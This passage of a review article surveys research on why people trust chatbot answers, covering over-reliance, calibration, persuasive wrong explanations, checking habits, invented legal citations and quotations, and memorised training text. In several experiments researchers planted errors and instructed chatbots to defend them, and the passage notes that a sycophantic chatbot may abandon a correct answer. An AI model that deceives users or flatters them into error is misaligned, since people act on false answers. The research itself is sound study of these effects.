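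The study was designed mainly to compare a human-like voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, with a flat, mechanical one. Participants found the human-like voice much warmer and more trustworthy, but the voice made no significant difference to their choices, confidence or the time they took. The data rule out all but a small difference in confidence. The estimate for changes of diagnosis is too imprecise to rule out a large one, because so few people changed their minds when the AI agreed with them.

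Most participants were under 35, and they judged the symptoms of invented patients instead of their own. The researchers, who are not doctors, did not determine which diagnoses were correct. The experiment therefore shows how readily people defer to an AI, but not how often they accept a wrong answer.

A person can judge each piece of evidence fairly and still hold on to the same conclusion. *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured bias both in how people treated individual snippets of information and in their overall belief. Its preliminary findings show strong confirmation bias in overall belief. Neither interacting with an AI nor receiving guidance on how to prompt it made a significant difference, even though the AI was better than the human groups at identifying credible information. Preliminary null results are weak evidence,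 and a larger study might find a modest effect in either direction.

### Political views and the credibility of news

Political news is useful for studying confirmation bias because people already have opinions about it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi reports a laboratory experiment at LUISS, a university in Rome, in which 76 people judged whether short news items were true or false. Each person saw 30 items, 21 of them true, and could earn up to €15 for correct answers. They had already stated their positions on foreign policy, immigration, the economy and LGBT rights.

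The items came in three sets of ten. In the first set, the false items were real hoaxes written by people. In the second, GPT-4 had written them, but participants did not know this. The third set also contained false items by GPT-4, and each item came with an estimate from another AI system, Grok, of how likely it was to be true.

Manghi combined a person's politics and the truth of an item into one number that measures how strongly politics pushes the person towards a mistake:

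pressure = B × L × (2F − 1)

B is the person's position on the issue, from −1 (most progressive) to +1 (most conservative). L is +1 if the item supports the conservative side and −1 if it supports the progressive side. F is 1 for a false item and 0 for a true one. Someone who strongly favours restricting immigration has a pressure of +1 when reading a false story about excessive migration, because believing it would suit them, and also when reading a true story that supports more open borders, because rejecting it would suit them. The pressure is −1 when the answer that suits them is correct.

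| Set of news items | Wrong answers | False items accepted | True items rejected | Rise in errors per unit of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False items by people | 18.2% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 6.3 points |
| False items by GPT-4 | 16.2% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.3 points |
| False items by GPT-4, with AI estimates | 19.6% | 7.5% | 12.3% | 15.2 points |

The middle columns are shares of all answers, not of the false or true items alone. The overall error rate did not differ significantly between the sets. People were no worse at spotting false news written by GPT-4, and the AI estimates did not make them more accurate. They rejected more true items when they had the estimates than in the second set, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

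People's errors tended to match their political views, most strongly when they could see the AI's estimate. By Manghi's figures, people in the last set whose strong views favoured the wrong answer were about 30 percentage points more likely to make a mistake than people whose equally strong views favoured the right one. In the first set, the difference was about 13 points.

Seeing an AI verdict may make people more partisan, but the study can't establish this because everyone saw the sets in the same order, and each set drew on a different pool of just 16 stories. The link between politics and errors almost disappeared in the second set, although nothing had visibly changed for the participants. That dip could be chance (p = 0.25), but it shows how much the link can vary from one batch of stories to the next. Manghi found that the increase in the last set remained after adjusting for topic,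 political direction and truth, so differences between the stories are a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

Participants tended to disregard AI estimates near the middle of the scale, whether or not the estimates suited their politics. Their political views seem to have affected how they read the news more than how they treated the AI. Manghi also warns against assuming that people were defending their side. A reader who believes that migration is out of control will find a story about it more plausible, as anyone would with a report that fits what they think they know.

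### Confidence without knowledge

Confirmation bias needs a prior belief, but people often ask chatbots about things they know nothing about. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with 301 participants. Each saw 40 questions, either trivia or multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. People without specialist knowledge get about 35% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% by guessing.

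The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigns internally to the answer it gives. Chatbots do not normally display this number. They used two measures. One, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To calculate it, they sorted the N answers into bins by confidence and took

ECE = Σ (number of answers in bin / N) × |average confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

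For example, if people are 90% confident in half the answers but only 60% of those are right, and 60% confident in the other half, of which 50% are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. Participants had a much larger error than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy.

The other measure shows whether people can tell correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

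| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' confidence was a fairly good guide to when they were likely to be wrong, but very little of that information reached the reader. This result is more telling than the calibration error, which the choice of questions might explain. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants may have rated the answers as they would a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions, which are more often right. They would then seem overconfident in the experiment even if their expectations were reasonable in daily life. But this would not explain why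 they rated wrong answers almost as highly as right ones.

Participants who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. On average, they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer, even though it was wrong about half the time. Confirmation bias is unlikely to explain this much agreement, because most participants knew too little to have a firm view of their own to confirm.

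### Length, tone and explanations

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some opened with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest.

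When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which an answer's wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence in the answers better matched their accuracy, and people were better at spotting errors. Their own answers did not improve, however, since people can know that the model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that a confident tone is not always the most persuasive. In the study, 304 Americans used a slider to show how far they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion, read an AI response and then moved the slider again. The slider could not rest at 50%, so everyone had to take a side. The responses were either sparse or rich in facts, statistics and sources, and they sounded unsure, moderately confident or certain.

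Wu and colleagues distinguished shifting a belief, such as going from 60% to 85% agreement after a supportive response, from switching sides, such as going from 60% to 40% after an opposing one. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less effective at getting people to switch sides, possibly because certainty reassures people who already lean the same way and puts off those who don't.

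A surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position. Often they had misunderstood which side the AI was on, and such shifts were more common when the response was worded tentatively. A hedged objection can therefore strengthen the belief it was meant to challenge if the reader mistakes it for support. Researchers miss this drawback of cautious wording when they measure only how confident people are in the answer.

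An explanation can make a false claim more believable than a bare verdict would. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate 20 statements each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their rating. Some got only the verdict ("This is false"), while others also got a reason written by GPT-3. The researchers produced the wrong explanations on purpose, but a model can produce the same kind of text by accident when it hallucinates, meaning that it presents a false or invented statement as fact.

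| Effect of wrong feedback on belief in news headlines | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations did real harm, but in both columns the AI's verdict alone, with no reasons given, produced about 70% of the combined effect.

Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how far ratings could move in each direction. If someone correctly rates a true headline at 4.5, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only 0.5 points, while a wrong one can lower it by 3.5.

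The quality of the reasoning mattered in some cases. The researchers classed an explanation as logically invalid when the verdict would not follow from it even if everything in it were true. For false headlines, invalid explanations produced ratings 0.35 lower than valid ones, which roughly cancels the average benefit of having an explanation. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were no better protected than others. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after a wrong explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their ability to judge it.

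### References and ease of reading

References can also make an answer more persuasive. In *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) argue that language models should cite their sources, but they also point to earlier research in which a citation alone made people trust a text more. Models at the time often invented references or cited documents that did not support the claim, so a reference protects readers only if they open it. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which the amount of detail, the cited sources and the consistency of a response all influenced people's fact-checking decisions and their reliance on the AI.

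Readers have sensible reasons for using these cues. A long, detailed answer with references is harder for a person to write without knowledge. It usually means that they have done some work, which makes them more likely to be right. A language model can produce a page of fluent explanation as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one, so the cues lose most of their value, but readers still respond to them.

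Surface and content may also interact. In *Improving Quality or Catering to Users?*, Li, Wang and Sun (2025) found that answers matching people's expectations took less mental effort to process. Such answers raised trust when the information was low-quality but lowered it when the information was high-quality. If that holds more widely, matching expectations helps an answer mainly when its information is poor, and readers of a good answer may even prefer to learn something unexpected.

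### Answers that change people's minds

People often accept chatbot answers that contradict their beliefs, which suggests that agreement is not the main reason they believe chatbots. Participants in the self-diagnosis experiment abandoned their own choice in almost half of the cases where the AI disagreed, and a verdict without reasons lowered people's belief in true headlines. These beliefs were only minutes old or of little personal importance, so they may have been easy to give up.

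Conspiracy theories are a harder test because believers tend to hold on to them despite ordinary counterarguments. As Wu and colleagues recount, Costello and colleagues showed that a chatbot could help people reject such theories by talking with each person in depth and tailoring its counterarguments to what that person believed. Confirmation bias alone does not easily explain why this works. Evidently, reasons that address a person's own evidence can overcome at least some of their resistance.

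The same ability is dangerous when the chatbot is wrong. Danry and colleagues found that explanations could move people away from the truth as well as towards it, and users cannot tell from a persuasive answer alone which is happening. Someone who gives up a false belief after talking to a chatbot may have weighed its arguments carefully, or may have deferred to it as they would have if its claims were false.

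However, people can change their minds a lot and still have confirmation bias. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a belief (odds of 4 to 1) and considers an AI's verdict strong enough to multiply or divide those odds by three. A supporting verdict should raise their confidence by 12 percentage points, to 92% (12 to 1), and an opposing one should lower it by 23 points, to 57% (4 to 3). An unbiased person in this position should therefore move almost twice as far when contradicted. If people in an experiment move equally far in both directions, they may be resisting the contradiction.

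The evidence suggests that confirmation bias is a smaller part of the explanation when laypeople ask about unfamiliar subjects, where most acceptance looks like plain deference. Agreement seems to matter more among professionals who can compare the AI's answer with their own judgement, such as the clinicians, officials and pathologists in the earlier studies, though some of their extra trust in answers they agree with is reasonable. Because the laypeople and professionals were in different studies with different tasks, expertise may not explain the difference between them.

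### How to tell agreement from over-trust

To separate over-trust from confirmation bias, a study has to vary both whether the AI's answer is correct and whether it agrees with what the user already believes. Users who over-trust the AI would often accept wrong answers, even ones that contradict their beliefs. If confirmation bias is also at work, they would accept wrong answers more often when those answers match their beliefs.

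Even this design can mislead unless some participants get no AI answer. Suppose 90% of people who hold a false belief keep it after an AI confirms it, and 40% of people who hold a true belief drop it after an AI contradicts it. If 88% of the first group would have kept their false belief without the AI, and 5% of the second group would have dropped their true one, then confirmation added 2 percentage points of error and contradiction added 35, even though the raw percentages make confirmation look like the bigger problem. Confirmation can still do harm by making people more confident in a mistake, so a study also needs to measure confidence in the original belief, including among people who have switched.

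| Study | Varied whether the AI agreed with the user | Varied whether the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Yes, at random | No, it scored no diagnosis as correct |
| Wu and colleagues, opinion task | Yes, half supportive and half opposed | No, the statements were matters of opinion |
| Steyvers and colleagues | No, they did not ask for people's own answers first | Yes, through the models' own mistakes |
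| Danry and colleagues | No, they left the role of prior beliefs to later research | Yes, by design |

Manghi's experiment does not fit neatly into the table because it varied whether the news suited the reader's politics but kept the AI's estimate for each story fixed. Participants always saw news without an AI estimate before news with one, so practice or tiredness could affect the comparison. The pathology experiment comes closest to isolating false confirmation because it examined advice that repeated an expert's own error. However, it involved 28 specialists estimating cell percentages, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about chatbot users.

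Danry and colleagues may already have much of the data needed for a better test. Their participants rated every statement before seeing the AI's verdict, which was sometimes wrong. Comparing wrong verdicts that agreed with the first rating to those that disagreed would show how much more persuasive a false claim is when the reader already half believes it.

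## How often users check answers, and what gets through

A user who believes a false answer can still catch the mistake by opening a cited source, searching for the claim elsewhere or working the problem out by hand. Researchers know less about how often people run these checks than about how often they act on a wrong answer, which is easier to measure.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed evidence relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. They separate scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A patient may doubt a chatbot's advice and follow it anyway, or look it up and miss the error. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined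 scepticism. When fewer people accept wrong answers in these studies, it is often unclear whether they checked more or just ignored the AI more.

Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a booking is trying to sort out the booking, not judge the chatbot's accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on human conversation which found that listeners seldom question whether they are being told the truth unless something prompts them to.

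### What people say they do

People can distrust AI and still not check its answers. *New contexts, old heuristics* (Xu, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes visits to 52 people aged 18 to 24 in Bangalore and the New York area in mid-2023. Many had reservations about AI, but they put speed before accuracy when they used it to get things done. They judged its answers by habits formed on search engines and social media, which led them to overestimate both the AI and themselves. The sample was small and urban, and chatbots were new at the time.

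In a survey of knowledge workers that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. These answers depend on what people count as thinking critically or checking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one participant had a chatbot summarise an article. The researchers had planted errors in the summary, but the participant found it basically consistent with the article "after a rough review" and was among those who relied on it most. This person could truthfully tell a survey that they had reviewed the AI's work, so surveys probably overstate how often people check in a way that would catch an error.

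Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people chose between cars using either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. The chatbot sometimes gave wrong information. People found it more satisfying to use than the search engine, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### What people do when a chatbot is wrong

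Logs avoid the problem of self-report, but they don't record whether a user evaluated the answer. Users may open a source and only glance at it, or skip it because they already know the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore combined logs with planted errors. They gave 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, three kinds of task to do with GPT-4 under 15-minute time limits.

In one task, participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a ranking that the researchers had altered. For the moon, it moved water from second place to thirteenth and put a box of matches third, although experts put the matches last because they won't burn there. In another task, participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing with a chatbot that had changed 11 details. In the last task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen,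 and the chatbot supplied up to 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. The chatbot defended its errors when participants questioned them.

Participants in Liu and colleagues' study could check the ranking against common sense, the summary against the article and the travel details against the web. Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and for the summary and the trip, the researchers measured it as the share of planted errors left in the final text. For the ranking, they compared each person's result with and without the chatbot, and people did worse with the chatbot in both survival scenarios.

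A browser extension recorded scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers split the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar windows. Of the 154 groups they found, 54 passed their consistency tests, and 18 of those were associated with unusually high or low over-reliance. They interpreted these 18 groups as five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | Low over-reliance | High over-reliance |
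|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards | Five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Scrolled through the task page near the start | Pattern absent |
| Consulting the answer | Ranking | Read it, then ranked the items independently | Returned to it for each item |
| Editing | Summary | Changed particular words and sentences | Scrolled quickly to a prominent place and pasted a long passage |
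| Hesitating | Ranking | Pattern absent | Paused, asked a follow-up question, then accepted the answer |

The hesitation pattern, which covered nine people, shows how scepticism can fail to protect a user. These participants noticed that something was wrong, and one pointed out that there is no air on the moon. But they took their doubts back to the chatbot, which had instructions to defend its answer. One reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot and being convinced by it. A chatbot without such instructions might have admitted the error, but a sycophantic one might also have abandoned a correct answer, so asking the same chatbot again is a poor check. Confirmation bias does not explain these cases, because the participants disagreed with the chatbot at first and then gave in.

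Some of the other patterns are almost over-reliance by definition, since anyone who pastes whole paragraphs unedited will carry the planted errors into the final text. Reading the task first is more informative because it usually happens before the chatbot has had much influence. Several low-reliance participants said they already had an outline or an idea of what they wanted to write. But people who care more about the task may both read it carefully and catch more errors, so making everyone read first might not help.

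Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't take the experiment seriously. The time limits and low stakes may also have discouraged checking. The researchers wanted to compare behaviours, and their study is not a good basis for estimating how many errors an average user lets through.

### Following wrong answers to reasoning problems

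In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people follow a wrong answer they could check themselves. They used seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

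Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest. It gave a short explanation in both cases. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

People opened the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows the share of problems people solved in this experiment and in the third, which had 450 participants. Some of those participants received payment for correct answers and immediate feedback on each. The chatbot columns include problems where people chose not to open the chatbot.

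| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The figure of 79.8% overstates the harm done by the faulty chatbot, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. People without a chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong. Having a faulty chatbot lowered the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points across all problems. People opened it on 53% of the problems, so if it had no effect on the rest, it must have lowered the share of correct answers on those by about 27 points.

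Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before people consulted the chatbot, so their data can't show how much of the error comes from confirmation bias. Someone who already had the wrong answer, 10 cents, in mind would see the chatbot give the same answer, while someone with no answer in mind would be relying on the chatbot alone.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, which gave them less reason to check its answers. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate.

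### When skipping a check makes sense

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but they accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be reasonable. Their first experiment supports this. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it solved 51% of the problems on average, compared with 46% for people without it. If people had used it the same way whatever its accuracy, they would have matched the group without it even if it had been right only 36% of the time.

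The third experiment shows that whether a chatbot helps depends on how well people would do alone. With payment and feedback, people solved about 63% of the problems when they had the chatbot and 64% when they didn't. A chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped them, because they were now better at solving the problems themselves.

Whether to check a particular answer depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, d the probability that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of the check. A check is worth making if

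p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of answers are wrong and a three-minute check catches 90% of errors. The check is worthwhile only if a mistake would be worse than losing 3 / (0.02 × 0.9) = 167 minutes, or nearly three hours. A user can reasonably skip it for a film's release date but not for the dose of a medicine.

So the claim that skipping checks can be rational is correct, and it applies to much of what people ask chatbots. It also means that better models may not reduce the number of errors that get through. If users check a share v of all answers, the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is

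p × (1 − v × d)

Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, and its users respond by checking 10% of its answers instead of 70%. If checks still catch 90% of errors, the share of answers that are wrong and go uncaught only falls from 10% × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 3.7% to 4% × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 3.6%. Users save a lot of time, which may well be worthwhile, but they act on almost as many false answers as before.

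### Why people misjudge the risk

The argument for skipping checks depends on users knowing how often a chatbot is wrong. They usually have to guess from experience, and a run of correct answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If 6% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, a user would still have about a 1 in 22 chance of getting 50 correct answers in a row.

Users who check few answers can also underestimate how often a chatbot is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, and someone uses 200 of them but checks only one in ten. About ten of the 200 will be wrong, but the user can expect to find only one. A user who assumes that the unchecked answers were fine will put the error rate at 0.5%, conclude that checking is a waste of time and do even less of it. This can happen to someone who has no stake in the chatbot being right, so it isn't confirmation bias in the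 usual sense. Some errors show up without checking, such as code that crashes, but an invented quotation can stay in print for months.

An average error rate can also mislead. Suppose checking is worth the effort only when more than 5% of answers are wrong. A user asks 900 routine questions, of which the chatbot gets 1% wrong, and 100 obscure ones, of which it gets 20% wrong. Checking just the obscure answers would be well worth the effort, since they contain 20 of the 29 errors, even though the overall error rate of 2.9% is below the 5% threshold.

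Hallucinations seem to be unevenly spread. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Farquhar and colleagues showing that they cluster at the limits of a model's knowledge. But users have trouble telling where those limits are. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people rated wrong answers almost as highly as right ones. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a field experiment with management consultants suggesting that even experts may struggle to identify the tasks an AI performs poorly.

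### Cost, haste and expertise

If the effort of checking deters people, making checks easier should help. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which adding sources to answers made people less likely to rely on wrong ones. Adding explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers and ask fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

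Raising the reward for accuracy should help too. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received payment and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while those who received neither rejected 20%. The first group also followed slightly more of the chatbot's correct answers, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both, the experiment can't show whether the payment or the feedback made the difference.

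Participants still followed 58% of the wrong answers. By the end, they had seen enough feedback to know that the chatbot was often wrong, but some may have sensibly decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble, rather than being careless. A correct answer earned them only 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery, and a minute is also worth 20 cents to someone who values their time at $12 an hour. If half of the chatbot's answers are wrong, a minute of checking that catches every error gains 10 cents on average, leaving the lottery aside. Experiments with small rewards therefore can't show how people behave when a mistake would have serious consequences.

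Time pressure clearly makes people worse at solving problems, but two experiments do not show that it makes them more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants 30 seconds for each problem. On problems without the chatbot, the limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%. But people under time pressure opened the chatbot slightly less often than the others (49.9% of the time against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may have hidden some of the effect. In the pathology experiment in the previous section, time pressure seemed to weaken false confirmation.

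Expertise mainly affects d, the chance that a check succeeds. Rereading an answer on an unfamiliar subject takes little effort but reveals few errors, since the reader has nothing to compare it with. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. Of the two, only trust made such a difference in the second experiment.

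A lack of expertise can also stop correct information from getting through. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public tried to identify the health problem in ten medical scenarios. Some used one of three models, while a control group used whatever resources they normally would. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. More checking would not fix this, because the problem was in how people and models exchanged information.

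### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have the expertise and the databases to check a citation, and a strong reason to do so. Yet courts keep finding references to cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists court decisions that found such references in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide database. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software company Vaquill (2026). In mid-May it had listed 1,434, so it had grown by about five cases a day. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) reports 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October.

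These totals don't measure how often lawyers fail to check. Charlotin's database covers cases in which a party relied on AI-invented material, usually citations but sometimes other kinds of argument. It excludes false citations that had other causes. It also lacks filings in which AI caused no trouble and inventions that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate what share of AI-assisted filings go wrong. The rapid growth in cases may reflect wider use of AI, closer scrutiny by courts or both.

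AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that an American judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the penalty comes to $1,900. Suppose it takes two minutes, or $10 of his time, to check whether a case exists, and the check is always right. As a rough estimate, checking then saves money if more than one citation in 190 is invented, or more than one in 95 if courts notice only half of the inventions.

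Those thresholds are probably too high because they don't include the damage to the lawyer's reputation, which Charlotin told AFP is left "in tatters". He added that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits, and the judge in this case granted part of the lawyer's motion. A lawyer who expects only a small fine may therefore see less reason to check than a client or a court would.

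Much of the harm also falls on other people. In a January 2026 ruling that AFP quotes, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented citations waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, and can harm the judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. A lawyer who considers only their own risk will check less than other people would want, even if they know roughly how often the AI is wrong.

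Courts can change this balance by deciding who is liable for a mistake. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case about misleading information from an airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The ruling gives companies a reason to check their chatbots so that customers don't have to. When a lawyer submits an invented citation, courts have generally treated it as the lawyer's own failure to verify.

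The fact that an invented case tends to support the argument of the lawyer who cites it is weak evidence of confirmation bias. Lawyers look for supporting cases because that is their job, and a chatbot that invents cases on request will invent helpful ones, even for a lawyer who privately expects to lose. Better evidence would come from comparing how often lawyers check AI-generated cases that help their side and cases that hurt it, but the court totals don't include this comparison. If lawyers checked the unhelpful cases more often, and their duties to the client and the court didn't fully explain the difference, confirmation bias would be a plausible cause.

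### Invented quotations in journalism

Journalists face a similar problem with quotations. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of leading newspapers in Belgium and the Netherlands, had publicly discussed how AI might change journalism. According to Press.pl's *Sztuczna, kusząca, niebezpieczna* ("Artificial, tempting, dangerous"), a Polish article from December 2026, several dozen quotations in pieces he wrote around the turn of 2026 cannot be verified anywhere. An untraceable quotation could come from an unrecorded conversation, but that explanation is less convincing when there are dozens. The article presents his story as a warning to people fascinated by AI. Fascination suggests too much trust in the tool, which is closer to automation bias than to confirmation bias, although the number of untraceable quotations doesn't show why he believed them.

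A quotation can also be false when its content is roughly right. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a list of mishaps kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that the New York Times attributed a quotation to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was an AI-generated summary of his views, not his words. A reporter who asked only whether the statement sounded like Poilievre might well have let it through, because a good summary of someone's views sounds like them. Catching such an error requires checking for the exact words in a recording, a transcript or a published speech.

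Some of Tobitt's other cases involve deliberate deception, such as an AI-written column that the Mississippi Free Press published under the name of an author who did not exist. The editors also accepted a claim without checking it, in this case about who had written the piece. They noticed nothing suspicious until the supposed author sent an invoice with a different name on it.

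## How other people's words and ideas get into AI text

Unlike an invented quotation, copied text has a real source, but it reads as new and the answer doesn't show that someone else wrote it. Other people's material can get into an answer in three ways. The model may reproduce a passage it memorised during training, the tool may fetch a web page during the task and reuse its wording, or the model may restate someone's idea in new words. The common division of copying into verbatim text, paraphrase and ideas comes from a study of GPT-2, an early language model, by Jooyoung Lee and colleagues.

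Other people's words and ideas are already in the text when the user starts reading, so confirmation bias plays no part in putting them there. It could matter afterwards, if people check less carefully when they agree with what they read.

### Text memorised in training

Language models learn by predicting the next word of their training text. They mostly pick up general patterns this way, but they can also memorise particular passages, especially ones that occur many times. Researchers had shown before 2024 that a determined user can extract such passages, for example by giving a model the opening of a document and letting it continue. OpenAI maintained that models rarely reproduced them otherwise.

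*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the first measurement of how often chatbots reproduce text from their training data in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make them do so. The researchers call this non-adversarial reproduction. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of writing, including travel blogs, tutorials, film reviews and encyclopedia articles. Because the developers don't disclose their training data, the researchers searched for text from the answers in 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022.

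Any text shares short strings with the web, so Aerni and colleagues counted only strings of at least 50 characters, or about eight words. Their main measure, the overlap rate, is the share of a text's characters that lie in such strings. For a text of n characters,

overlap rate = (number of characters i with Lᵢ ≥ 50) / n

where Lᵢ is the length of the longest string containing character i that also appears word for word in the web sample. They subtracted whatever the string had in common with the prompt, so that a model would not score for repeating a quotation the user had typed.

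The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and requests for encyclopedia articles produced the most, at over 27%. The researchers also analysed 72,839 replies from real conversations with somewhat older models and found similar rates.

Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, which is a line or two of print, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters. If those rates applied independently to each text, someone who had a chatbot write 100 texts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one 100-character match, but only a 1% chance of a 1,000-character one. In one extreme case, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Of the longest matches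 from each of nine models, six contained computer code.

For comparison, they took stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online too recently for the models to have seen them. The median overlap rate for human writers was zero in all three categories, while for the models it was as high as 7.5%. But the human mean for film reviews was over 7%, because a few reviewers had copied wholesale. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped with the web by at least 80%, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copied from other sites.

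### Why overlap is not yet plagiarism

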